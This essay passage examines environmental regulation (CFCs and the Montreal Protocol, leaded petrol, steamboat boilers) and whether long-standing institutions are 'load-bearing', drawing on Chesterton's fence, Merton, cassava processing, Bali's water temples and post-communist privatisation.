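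In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. No model had predicted such a hole in the ozone layer, because the models left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the polar winter.

Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had proved that chlorine caused the ozone hole. Aircraft were taking the decisive measurements over Antarctica that same month. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, developing countries got ten more years, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Members could tighten the limits as evidence came in, which made the treaty the kind of correctable decision that Collingridge recommended. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production.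 Industrial countries stopped almost all of it by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010.

In 2009, a NASA team led by Paul Newman modelled what would have happened if there had been no controls and production of CFCs and similar chemicals had grown by 3 percent a year. In the model, the world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet radiation in summer had more than doubled at northern mid-latitudes. The chemistry behind this forecast is strong, but the assumption of steady growth is weak, because people would surely have cut production at some point as the damage grew. The model shows what the controls prevented only if the alternative was to do nothing for ninety years. Even with a later treaty, some of the damage would have been severe.

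CFCs released before the controls are still damaging the ozone layer because they stay in the air for decades. A scientific panel reviews the ozone layer every four years. In its 2022 assessment, summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The panel has published the executive summary of its next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

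The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress because weather also affects it. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) puts that year's greatest ozone shortfall at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. The US atmospheric agency (NOAA, 2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and reports that it would have been larger still with the chlorine levels of 2000. To separate recovery from weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, looked for the pattern of change that falling CFC levels should produce and found it in the observations.

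The ozone layer may recover later than the panel expected in 2022. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that recovery could be delayed by up to a decade, partly because of debris from spacecraft.

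Monitoring has exposed one serious violation. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. But the monitoring network has few stations in many regions, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that the treaty's members failed to agree on how to run new ones when they met in November 2026.

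### Why the delays differed

The dates for leaded petrol are American until the last milestone. For CFCs, the first rule is American and the later ones are international.

| | Steamboat boilers | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 1817 | 1922 | 1974 |
| First binding rule | 1838 | 1973 | 1978 |
| Turning point in the evidence | 1836 | 1965 | 1985 |
| Main rule | 1852 | 1985 | 1987 |
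| Years from warning to first rule | 21 | 51 | 4 |
| Years from warning to turning point | 19 | 43 | 11 |
| Years from turning point to main rule | 16 | 20 | 2 |
| **Years from warning to main rule** | **35** | **63** | **13** |
| Last milestone | 1914, common engineering code | 2021, end of road use worldwide | 2010, end of most production in developing countries |
| Years from warning to last milestone | 97 | 99 | 36 |

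Some of these dates involve judgement, as Ogburn's did for industrial accidents. Anyone who thinks Needleman's 1979 work settled the case against lead would put the turning point 14 years later. The total would still be 63 years, but even more of them would have passed before the case was settled.

Everyone could see steamboats explode, and the remedy still came slowly. With lead, though, the visibility of the harm clearly mattered. The same chemical killed refinery workers within days and harmed children over years. The companies redesigned their plants soon after the workers died, but the public went on breathing the exhaust for another half-century. A child who loses a few IQ points has no obvious injury, and by the time the effect appears on a test, it could have many other causes.

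CFCs did their damage even more slowly, but independent scientists were looking for it. Governments paid for much of the atmospheric research, whereas the lead industry paid for most of the research on leaded petrol. The British team in Antarctica had been measuring ozone since the 1950s for other reasons, so it had a record from before the damage, while nobody had comparable blood samples from before leaded petrol.

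Substitutes also made these harms easier to control. Spray cans could use other gases or a simple pump, so the first CFC ban cost little. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, but DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop new chemicals in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. Ethanol was a possible substitute for lead in petrol from the start, because it also prevents knocking. But General Motors could patent the lead additive, and refineries needed far less of it. Lead became much less attractive once new cars needed catalytic converters, which it damaged. Steamboat owners could keep using steam if they built and ran their boilers better, though that also cost money.

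Only a few dozen companies made CFCs, so the treaty was easier to negotiate and enforce than a rule for thousands of boat owners. The number of companies cannot explain the whole difference, though, because for years a single company supplied all the tetraethyl lead in the United States. That company was easy to regulate, but it also had the money and motive to dominate the research.

The last difference is who bore the costs. Steamboat owners bore part of the cost of an explosion, but the companies selling leaded petrol bore almost none of the cost of a child's lost IQ. With CFCs, the largest manufacturers could expect to earn money from the substitutes, and rich countries set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer ones switch. Without it, India and China might well have stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, and their growing use of CFCs could have cancelled much of the reduction elsewhere. The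 fund still operates, and according to the Ozone Secretariat, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027–29, including $360 million in new money.

Three cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered, especially since CFCs had several of the advantages at once. The ozone layer could also recover, and a treaty signed after irreversible damage would have achieved much less.

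Some remedies also caused new harms. Refiners replaced part of the lead with a chemical called MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks and made well water undrinkable in parts of the United States. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty's members agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs too.

### Late lessons and false alarms

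The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, has published two collections of such histories. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covered 14 cases, including asbestos, overfishing and CFCs. Its editors asked each contributor when the first credible warning came, what people did about it, what the consequences were and what others could learn. They asked contributors to judge decisions by what people knew at the time. The editors drew 12 lessons, including to monitor for longer, to look for gaps in knowledge, and to keep regulators independent of the industries they regulate. The second volume (2013) added 20 studies, including one on leaded petrol.

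The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of the cases the editors chose are "false negatives", in which people ignored a warning of a real danger. Such cases can show how people come to ignore a good warning, so the lesson about industry-funded research is sound. But a government deciding how readily to act on warnings also needs to know how often they prove right, which cannot be learned from cases chosen this way.

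Suppose acting on a warning costs $1 million and prevents $20 million of harm if the warning is right. If 10 of 100 warnings are right, acting on all 100 costs $100 million and prevents $200 million of harm, so it is worthwhile despite the 90 false alarms. If only 3 are right, acting on all 100 still costs $100 million but prevents only $60 million of harm. A book about the warnings that people wrongly ignored would read much the same in both cases, so it would do little to help readers tell which case they are in.

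The agency did look for false alarms. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency found no example strong enough to include in the first volume, although it thought the Y2K computer bug might be worth studying. In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. Irish Environment quotes critics calling them "environmental hoaxes" and "eco-myths". Hansen and Tickner accepted only four as cases in which a government had regulated a risk that turned out not to be real: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, limits on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a disease of maize. They concluded that in most of the others the risk was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or no government had acted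 on the alarm.

This is good evidence that the critics' lists were unreliable, but 4 in 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be false, because the 88 cases were the ones critics had complained about, not a sample of all warnings. A strict definition also kept the count low by excluding alarms that frightened the public without leading to regulation, and unsettled cases, some of which will presumably turn out to be false. The count also leaves out useful products that companies never developed because they expected a ban.

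False alarms are also hard to identify because when a government restricts a product early, nobody finds out what the product would have done, and the restriction can look unnecessary because it worked. Opinions can also change quickly. In 1984, when the forecast of ozone loss was down to a few percent, a critic could reasonably have called the American ban on CFC spray cans an overreaction. The following year, British measurements showed a much larger loss over Antarctica.

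## What makes an institution load-bearing?

An institution is load-bearing if something else fails without it. For more than two centuries, writers have argued that reformers tend to discover too late which institutions these are. A boiler inspector, for example, can look like a needless expense when the district has had no explosions for twenty years.

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

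1. Institutions often do work that nobody designed or recorded.
2. People tend to notice this work only when it stops.
3. Rebuilding an institution takes much longer than removing it.

Conclusion: a reformer should find out what an institution supports before removing it.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that often go unstated: that people can find out what the institution supports, and that the search is worthwhile given the damage it might prevent. Much of the disagreement is about these assumptions.

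### Burke, Chesterton, Hayek and Oakeshott

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the British member of Parliament Edmund Burke attacked the French revolutionaries for abolishing so much of the old order at once. He wrote that a mob can pull down more in half an hour than people using foresight can build in a century. He also observed that an untried plan can look better than an existing institution because its faults are not yet visible. In passages from the book reprinted as *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, he added that a state's prosperity may depend on "obscure and almost latent causes" that look unimportant at first.

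Burke's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He observed that Europe was flourishing just before the French Revolution and presumed that its old manners and opinions had helped on the whole. Europe might equally have flourished in spite of them.

The English writer G. K. Chesterton turned the argument into a rule in *The Thing* (1929). He imagines a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. Chesterton replies that somebody must have had a reason to put it there, and that a reformer who can't see the reason should "go away and think". Once reformers know the reason, they may decide that it was a bad one or no longer applies, and take the fence down. Chesterton gives the example of Joan of Arc, who he says was justified in not wearing a skirt because she knew why women wore them.

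Chesterton went well beyond this rule when he applied it to the family. He began, as the rule requires, by naming some of the work families do. Parents look after children out of affection, he argued, and replacing them would take paid officials, each minding perhaps a hundred children. But he also dismissed all attempts to alter the family as "mere talk and tomfoolery", although his rule allows people to move a fence once they understand it.

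Burke's latent causes, unlike a fence, may have no builder whose reason a reformer can hope to discover. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how useful institutions could arise without a designer. Hayek's text in *freedom reason and tradition* (Center for Economic Liberty, 2014) contrasts an English tradition of liberty, based on unplanned institutions that people only partly understood, with a French tradition that tried to construct a utopia. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that because groups follow partly different rules, the more effective rules have a chance to prevail. He therefore recommended "submission to undesigned rules and conventions" whose importance people largely do not understand.

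Cato Unbound's *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work* (2009) criticises Hayek for writing this immediately after praising gradual experiment. The two ideas are in tension, since rules can compete only if some people break with the old ones. Hayek's mechanism also works better for village customs than for national constitutions, because hundreds of villages can try different customs and copy the ones that succeed, while a country has only one constitution at a time. According to Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, Carl Menger, an economist who studied undesigned institutions decades before Hayek, warned against assuming that they are better than designed ones.

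The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott argued for caution without assuming that old institutions contain hidden wisdom. He described conservatism as a disposition to prefer "the familiar to the unknown", as quoted in Liberty Fund's *On Being a Conservative Philosopher*. Pollack, in *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont’d*, quotes his main reason, which is that a change is always larger than the one people planned and brings both gains and losses, which fall unequally on people. This is a good argument against changes that nobody needs. It is less convincing when circumstances are changing anyway, because keeping an old rule in new conditions also has unplanned effects. For example, American courts kept the old law of negligence while factories replaced workshops, and injured workers suffered as a result.

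### Work that the participants cannot explain

In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1957) distinguished a practice's manifest functions, the useful effects its participants intend and recognise, from its latent functions, the useful effects they neither intend nor recognise. For example, the Hopi of the American Southwest held ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies also gave scattered members of the group a regular occasion to meet, which may have strengthened the group. An observer who checked only the rainfall would miss this effect and call the ceremonies superstition.

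Merton's longest example was the political machine, the boss-run and often corrupt party organisation of many American cities. In passages collected in *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, he describes how its local agents helped poor families as friends, without the condescension of charity. The boss gave businesses one person to deal with in a divided government, and the machine offered careers to people whom respectable employers shut out. Reformers regularly threw the bosses out, but their victories seldom lasted because these needs remained.

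Merton concluded that abolishing a structure without providing another to do its work is "doomed to failure". That is stronger than his evidence, since he had just written that such reforms were typically, though not necessarily, short-lived. The political machine also came back after reform, which is different from a collapse. Removing an institution that people need can break something else, or the institution can return.

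A recipe for cassava has become the standard example of a practice with a hidden function. Cassava, or manioc, is a tropical root, and its bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them. University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints human evolution researcher Joseph Henrich's account of how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make it safe. Women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days, and then bake them. The work takes about a quarter of the women's day.

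Henrich imagines a mother who decides that all this is meant to remove the bitter taste. She finds a much shorter method that does so and drops the other steps. Nobody gets sick at first, but years later her family develops symptoms of chronic cyanide poisoning, including goitres and paralysis of the legs. She could hardly have known, because the old method worked so well that she had rarely, if ever, seen anyone with the disease. Henrich calls such steps causally opaque, meaning that the people who follow them cannot easily tell what each one does. He argues that the old method developed over generations as people copied their healthier and more successful neighbours.

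In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin doubted that the Tukanoans were acting on faith. They asked Darna Dufour, who had done most of the original research, whether the last steps affected the taste. Dufour replied that letting the mixture stand gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, and takes time but little effort. Since the laborious early steps have obvious benefits, the Tukanoans may have a sensible reason for every step, although Mercier and Morin acknowledge that people may have learned to like the taste because their families already made bread that way.

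Their reply weakens Henrich's claim about blind copying, but it makes the reformer's task harder. A reformer who followed Chesterton's rule would ask why the mixture has to stand and would be told, truthfully, that it is for the taste. If the reformer then found a quicker way to produce the same flavour, they would feel free to drop the step, and the last of the cyanide would stay in the bread. Patheos' *Chesterton's Fence and Technology* (2023) similarly says that looking for the use of a practice like this one can mislead.

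People have shortened the processing of cassava, with terrible results. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, review African outbreaks of konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently cripples the legs after weeks of eating badly processed bitter cassava and too little protein. More than 1,000 people developed it in northern Mozambique during a drought in 1981. Published papers had reported 6,788 cases by 2009, which is certainly an undercount. Researchers have not settled which compound does the damage, but every major epidemic has been linked to shortened processing.

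The people who took these shortcuts were hungry, not overconfident. Hans Rosling, a doctor who investigated the 1981 outbreak, recalled that everyone had always known the roots needed three days of processing. But after a bad harvest, farmers sold all their processed cassava at record prices, came home hungry and ate raw roots from the fields. A reader quotes Rosling's account in a comment on Mercier and Morin's essay. The outbreaks are strong evidence that the processing steps matter, but they do not show that people who reason about their traditions usually get them wrong.

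A step can also seem useless because it works only in combination with another. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* (Fogarty and Hoyle, 2026) gives four common steps rough, illustrative values. Peeling removes 50 percent of the cyanide, soaking removes 31 percent of what remains, and cooking removes 45 percent of what is left then. Grating removes none by itself, but it breaks open the plant's cells, so Fogarty and Hoyle assume that it raises the figure for soaking to 41 percent. With all four steps, about 16 percent of the cyanide remains (0.5 × 0.59 × 0.55). Without grating, about 19 percent remains. Someone who tested each step separately would discard grating and leave about a sixth more cyanide in the food.

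### How a practice becomes load-bearing

Brian Schrader's essay *Load-Bearing Walls* adds that people may come to depend on a practice long after it began. Schrader's friends met for years to play the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, usually three weeks out of four. Some began to use the free week to paint figures for the game, and one evening somebody remarked that they had in effect started a weekly church group. By then the game no longer mattered much, and they relied on the meetings for company, as people once relied on the clubs whose decline Robert Putnam described.

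Chesterton's rule requires reformers to learn why a fence was built before they remove it, but that reason may have little to do with what depends on the fence now. Suppose a farmer put up a fence to hold cattle. The cattle are gone, but the fence now keeps a bank of earth from sliding onto the road. A reformer who knew only why it was built would take it down. To avoid the landslide, the reformer has to check what the fence is holding back today.

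Schrader also points out that an oppressive institution can be load-bearing. Slavery, for example, supported the plantation economy of the American South, and slaveholders used this as an argument for keeping it. But calling an institution load-bearing is only a prediction about what will happen if it is removed. Schrader would still abolish oppressive institutions, after identifying any useful work they do and finding another way to do it.

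While reformers study an institution, people continue to live with the harm it does. Another year spent studying a fence across a road means another year of travellers walking around it, but a year spent studying slavery takes a year of freedom from enslaved people. That harm was great enough to justify abolishing slavery first and dealing with any damage abolition caused afterwards. Merton observed that a practice can serve some groups and harm others, and may survive because a powerful group imposes it. So the people who benefit from an institution should not be the only ones to decide how long the inquiry lasts.

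### Why a harmless removal is poor evidence about the next one

Suppose five supports share a load of 100 equally, and each can carry up to 30. At first each carries 20. If someone removes one support, the other four carry 25 each and still hold. If someone removes a second, the remaining three would have to carry 33.3 each, which is over their limit, so all three fail and the load falls.

Before each removal, a reformer could see only that the structure was standing. Each support began with room for another 10, and the first removal used up half of that room with no visible effect. None of the five was load-bearing at the start, because the other four could carry its load. After the first removal, each of the remaining four was load-bearing, although nobody had touched them. An institution can therefore become load-bearing because people come to rely on it more, as Schrader's friends did,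 or because other institutions that could have shared its work are gone.

A harmless removal is some evidence that the supports are strong. Suppose the reformer does not know how much each support can carry and thinks any figure from 20 to 60 is equally likely. The first removal brings the structure down if the figure is below 25, which has a chance of 5 in 40, or 12.5 percent. If the structure stands, the figure must be between 25 and 60. The second removal brings it down if the figure is below 33.3, which now has a chance of 8.3 in 35, or about 24 percent. The same reasoning gives the chance for a third removal.

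| Supports left | Load on each | Result if each can carry 30 | Chance that this removal causes collapse, if capacity is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | All stand | – |
| 4 | 25 | All stand | 12.5% |
| 3 | 33.3 | All fail | 24% |
| 2 | 50 | – | 62.5% |

Each success rightly makes the reformer more confident in the supports, but each removal is riskier than the last because the extra load on each remaining support grows, from 5 to 8.3 to 16.7. The percentages depend on the assumed range. If each support could carry 200, a reformer could safely remove four. Institutions also seldom share their work equally.

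People can wrongly conclude that grating cassava is useless if they try it without the soaking that must follow. They can make the same mistake about a support in the opposite way, by removing it and seeing no harm because the other supports take on its load.

### Objections and replies

Merton's work contains an objection to too much caution. A society may need a job done without needing the institution that does it now, because the same function can be "diversely fulfilled by alternative items". For example, Nzwalo and Cliff describe a simple new way of wetting cassava flour that removes much of the cyanide, and rural communities in Mozambique and Tanzania have accepted it. But its inventors had to know that cyanide was the problem, so the possibility of replacing an institution is a reason to find out what it does. The alternative also has to be ready in time, since a family that relied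 on the political machine for coal in winter could not wait ten years for a welfare office.

From the late 1970s onwards, the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster argued that a useful effect does not explain why a practice exists, since many useful effects are accidents. An explanation must also show a feedback loop through which the benefit keeps the practice going, and sociologists who explained practices by their benefits seldom showed one.

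Elster's criticism undermines the inference that an institution must be doing good because it has lasted. Burke relied on that inference, and Hayek tried to justify it by appealing to competition between rules. Henrich explains cassava processing by a feedback loop in which people copy healthy neighbours, but a liking for sourdough could sustain the practice just as well. Even where such a loop exists, it favours practices that help a group survive, which, according to the University of Notre Dame, need not be more moral, truthful or pleasant than others. Elster's criticism does not weaken the case for examining an institution before removing it, because that case does not depend on why the institution exists, and an institution can be load-bearing by accident.

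Caution can also be mere attachment to the way things are. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If people think it would be bad to reduce some quantity and also bad to increase it, they should explain why the present amount is the best one. If they can't, they probably suffer from status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists.

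Someone who opposes going from five supports to four should therefore have a view about adding a sixth. One reasonable answer is that a sixth support would lower the load on each from 20 to 16.7, which may not be worth the price, while losing one would use up half the spare capacity. Bostrom and Ord accept answers of this kind, including the burden of making the change. Their test is harder to apply to an institution that a country either has or lacks, such as a monarchy, because it is not clear what the opposite of abolishing it would be.

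Critics can also complain that nothing could disprove the claim that an institution is load-bearing. Its defenders can treat any trouble after a removal as proof, and if there is none, they can say that other institutions have taken over or that the trouble is still coming. Schrader mentions a debate about whether rivalry with Carthage had kept the Roman republic stable, and notes that Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon nearly a century after that rivalry ended. Over a gap that long, a historian could blame almost anything. Burke remarked with approval that thinkers who look for the wisdom hidden in old prejudices "seldom fail" to find it.

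The complaint is fair if the claim is that every lasting institution supports something. Merton rejected that claim as premature, and University of Minnesota Duluth's *Sociological Theory*, a set of lecture notes, calls it tautological. But a claim about a particular institution is testable if its defenders say beforehand what will fail without the institution, for whom and how soon. The claim that bread will contain more cyanide if the mixture does not stand for two days is easy to check in a laboratory. Historical cases, such as officials bypassing Bali's water temples, are rougher tests.

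### Signs to look for beforehand

What people do in an institution is a better guide to whether it is load-bearing than its age or reputation. The political machine had a terrible reputation, and Schrader's painting evenings were fairly new, yet people relied on both. Merton advised observers to record who takes part in a practice, which alternatives it excludes, what it means to the participants, why they say they do it, and what else they regularly do there without noticing. One good sign is that people keep coming when the official purpose has lapsed, as Schrader's friends did in the weeks without a game. Another is that very different groups depend on the same organisation. The poor, businesses and ambitious outsiders all used the machine, almost certainly for different reasons.

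The observer can then ask what each of these groups would use instead, and whether it has room for them. An inspector measuring the load on each of the five supports would have seen it rise from 20 to 25, against a limit of 30. The equivalent measures in an organisation are overtime, queues and backlogs. If a government closes one court and waiting lists at the others double, those courts have little spare capacity, and closing another would be dangerous even though every case still gets a hearing. Several recent closures are themselves a warning, even if they went smoothly.

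Strikes, holidays and breakdowns can reveal what an institution does without anyone abolishing it. When the Atlantic cable broke down after 1866, cotton prices in Liverpool and New York drifted apart again. But short interruptions reveal only the harms that appear quickly. Skipping the last step in making cassava bread for a week would not reveal its purpose. For slower harms, an observer can look at places that gave up the institution long ago, after checking that nothing else there serves the same purpose.

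These signs can also show that an institution is safe to remove. It is probably not load-bearing if its users have alternatives with spare capacity, past interruptions caused no trouble, and similar places have managed without it for decades.

The observer also has to compare how long a failure would take to notice with how long it would take to repair. Failures that are slow in both respects are the most dangerous. Closing the British ozone station in Antarctica in 1975, for example, would have saved money and caused no visible harm for ten years. Satellites might still have revealed the ozone hole, but nobody could have gone back to take the missing measurements.

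## What happened when long-standing institutions were removed?

In the 1970s the Indonesian government bypassed the temples that had coordinated Bali's rice farming for centuries, and within a decade pests were destroying whole harvests. American states made divorce easier in the same years. Critics expected families to fall apart, but the suicide rate among women went down. Societies do depend on some institutions, but people have a mixed record of predicting which ones.

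### Bali's water temples

Balinese farmers grow rice in flooded terraces, which they fill from rivers through weirs and canals. Farmers who share a water source form an association called a subak. A field needs the most water at the start of a crop, when the dry soil has to soak, so if everyone plants at once, the fields downstream often get too little. Staggered planting spreads the demand, but then some field always has a crop in it, and rats, insects and diseases move from field to field. If a large block of neighbouring fields lies fallow at the same time, most of the pests die for lack of food and shelter. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) reports that pests take about 1 percent of the crop when farmers harvest together and can take more than half when they crop continually.

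The best schedule therefore has farmers plant at the same time within blocks large enough to starve the pests, and at different times across blocks to save water. No farmer can arrange this alone, and the water temples gave farmers a place to do it together. On the Petanu river, for example, one weir supplies ten subaks with 350 hectares between them. Their representatives meet once a year at a shared temple and agree on a cropping pattern. Priests conduct the rituals, but the farmers decide when to plant.

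Upstream farmers get the water first, so their reason for agreeing to anything is less obvious. Lansing and Miller explain it with a simple game between two farmers. Suppose a full harvest is 100, and the downstream farmer loses 30 for lack of water if both plant at the same time.

| | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest |
|---|---|---|
| They plant together | 100 | 70 |
| They stagger planting, and pests take half | 50 | 50 |
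| They stagger planting, and pests take a quarter | 75 | 75 |
| They plant together, and the upstream farmer shares water | 90 | 80 |

If staggered planting would lose half the crop to pests, both farmers want to plant at the same time. They only have to agree on a date, and neither gains by breaking the agreement, so the temple needs no power to punish. If pests would take only a quarter, the downstream farmer would rather stagger planting. The upstream farmer can then give up some water so that planting at the same time leaves both with more than three-quarters of a full crop. Fear of pests gives upstream farmers a reason to share water. In a 1998 survey, farmers in upstream subaks worried more about pests and those in downstream subaks worried more about water, which matches the game's prediction.

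The Green Revolution, a worldwide campaign to raise yields with new crop varieties, fertiliser and pesticides, reached Bali in the early 1970s. The government required farmers to grow two or three crops of the new rice a year, so farmers abandoned the temples' irrigation schedules. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70 percent of the terraces in south-central Bali. District officials were soon reporting "chaos in the water scheduling" and explosive growth in pest numbers. Plant breeders supplied a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, an insect, but the new rice was attacked by a virus. The next variety resisted the virus but succumbed to a fungus. Harvests fell steeply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly their entire crop.

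Farmers pressed to go back to coordinated planting, against the advice of the programme's consultants. Officials had dismissed the temples in their reports as a "rice cult", but by the mid-1980s they were beginning to see what the temples did. The state has since paid for new temples, according to *The Enchantment of Agriculture* (2015).

In 1993 the anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer published a computer simulation of 172 subaks on two Balinese rivers. It calculated rainfall, river flow, rice growth and the spread of pests. Each subak began with a random planting schedule. At the end of each year, it compared its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbours and copied the schedule of whichever had done best. Within ten simulated years the subaks had settled into coordinated blocks much like those the real temples maintained, and harvests had become larger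 and more equal. When the simulated pests did less damage, little coordination appeared. The model's predicted yields had a correlation of about 0.9 with real yields from two harvests in 1989.

The simulation shows that nobody had to design the system, but it contains no temples. If farmers can reach a good schedule by copying their neighbours, the temples are not strictly necessary, though copying takes up to ten years of poor harvests and an annual meeting can settle the schedule in a day. The simulation is therefore more direct evidence for the value of coordination than for the value of temples.

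*Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (Hauser-Schäublin, 2012) summarises other scholars' criticisms of Lansing's account. One is that Balinese lords helped run the irrigation, so it was less democratic than Lansing claimed. Another is that Lansing selected historical sources to fit the theory. These criticisms concern how the temples worked in earlier centuries and don't explain why harvests failed in the 1980s. The anthropologist Andrew Vayda's objection is more serious. The two insects that ravaged the new rice had been much less of a threat before the Green Revolution, so the temples may never have had to control them.

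*The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* (Thorburn, 2015) attributes the planthopper outbreaks to a different cause, insecticide spraying. Spraying killed the spiders and bugs that eat planthoppers, but planthopper eggs survived inside the leaves. A female lays 200 to 400 eggs and the life cycle takes 22 days, so planthoppers recovered faster than their predators. In 1985 and 1986 they destroyed about 275,000 hectares of rice in Indonesia, much of it on Java, where there were no water temples to bypass. When Indonesian farmers later learned to spray less, their yields rose slightly.

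The government changed the rice, the chemicals, the number of crops and the schedule together, so nobody can say how much of Bali's loss came from bypassing the temples. Insecticide probably caused a good part of the planthopper plague, but it can't have caused the chaos in the water supply. The programme also had large benefits. Indonesia's average rice yield rose from 2 to 4.5 tons a hectare, and by 1984 the country was growing all the rice it needed. Officials could have kept the annual meetings and still had much of that gain.

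### Steel axes on Cape York

The Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of Cape York in northern Australia, lost institutions after missionaries gave them a better tool, the steel axe. No one had abolished those institutions by decree. The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, who worked there from 1933 to 1935, described the result in *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians*, first published in 1952.

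Only men made and owned the old stone axes. Women used them constantly, especially to cut firewood, but had to borrow them from a husband or another male relative, so every loan confirmed men's authority. The stone came from quarries about 400 miles to the south. Men traded spears for it with their trading partners, often at large yearly gatherings where initiations also took place. The axe was also a religious totem, an object that a myth linked to a particular clan and its land.

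The missionaries gave steel axes to anyone they thought deserving, including women and young men. Older men who kept away from the mission sometimes had to borrow axes from these women and young men. Steel axes also made men need trading partners less, so the gatherings lost some of their purpose. No myth explained where the steel axe came from. Sharp wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system" and predicted that the people would give up their totemic beliefs altogether.

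In *Goods and Gods*, Taylor checked Sharp's account against fieldwork at Edward River, a former Anglican mission of about 280 people. Taylor began the fieldwork in 1968 and last returned in 1988. Church records suggested that Sharp had been right, since almost everyone had been baptised. But church attendance had fallen as soon as the state government took over the settlement, and adults and children could still recite their main totems without hesitation. The sacred sites Taylor mapped could be matched to Sharp's maps. Women still had to borrow axes from the men, who owned them.

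People had adjusted their beliefs to fit the new facts. In one old myth, two brothers set fire to a crowded hut. A version Taylor recorded adds that those who escaped unburnt became white people, while others became the ancestors of other races. The missionaries had forbidden people to expose the dead, and once the government had built permanent houses, families could no longer abandon a house after a death. So they developed a ceremony, with feasting and dances partly borrowed from Torres Strait Islanders, to make the house fit to live in again.

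Taylor thinks Sharp was wrong to assume that the belief system was a complete catalogue of the world with no room for additions. Sharp had listed more than 220 totems for a single clan of about 40 people. If the other 25 clans had as many, there would have been some 5,000 totems, covering almost everything. Taylor never found lists nearly that long. People at Edward River didn't expect to have a myth for everything. They assumed that somebody, perhaps a white man, had the story for pigs or alcohol.

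This is a fair test of Sharp's prediction about belief, but not of all of Sharp's claims. Most of the remaining Yir Yoront lived at another settlement, 65 km to the south, and Taylor worked mainly with their neighbours, whom Sharp had also studied. Taylor did not cover the old trade. The last large initiation took place in 1946. Taylor also found widespread alcohol abuse, neglected children and fighting that quite often ended in homicide, but did not try to explain their causes. By then the people had lived through missions, resettlement and government control, any of which could have done more harm than the introduction of steel axes.

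### Privatisation and death after communism

Under communism, a large state enterprise in many Russian towns ran the housing, the clinic, the day care and the holiday camp, as well as employing people. Governments across the former Soviet bloc sold or gave away such enterprises in the 1990s, some within two years. Death rates rose sharply over the same period. Male life expectancy in Russia had recovered to about 64 years in the late 1980s, but by 1994 it had fallen to 57.4, according to *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia*.

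Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed rapid privatisation for the rise in deaths. They defined mass privatisation as the transfer of at least a quarter of a country's large state enterprises within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Comparing post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002, they estimated that it raised the death rate of working-age men by 12.8 percent, and suggested unemployment as one reason. They found no clear effect in countries where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social organisation such as a church or union. This is consistent with the idea that such organisations can take over some of the work of a lost institution.

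In a letter to the *Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), the economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reran the analysis with three changes. They recoded one measure of privatisation to match its published description, allowed a year or two for the policy to affect deaths, and adjusted for each country's long-term trend. Any one of these changes greatly weakened the link between privatisation and mortality, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and the trend adjustment, privatisation appeared to *lower* mortality. In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010), they also found no sign that privatisation raised mortality when they compared Russian regions, and little support for unemployment as the mechanism.

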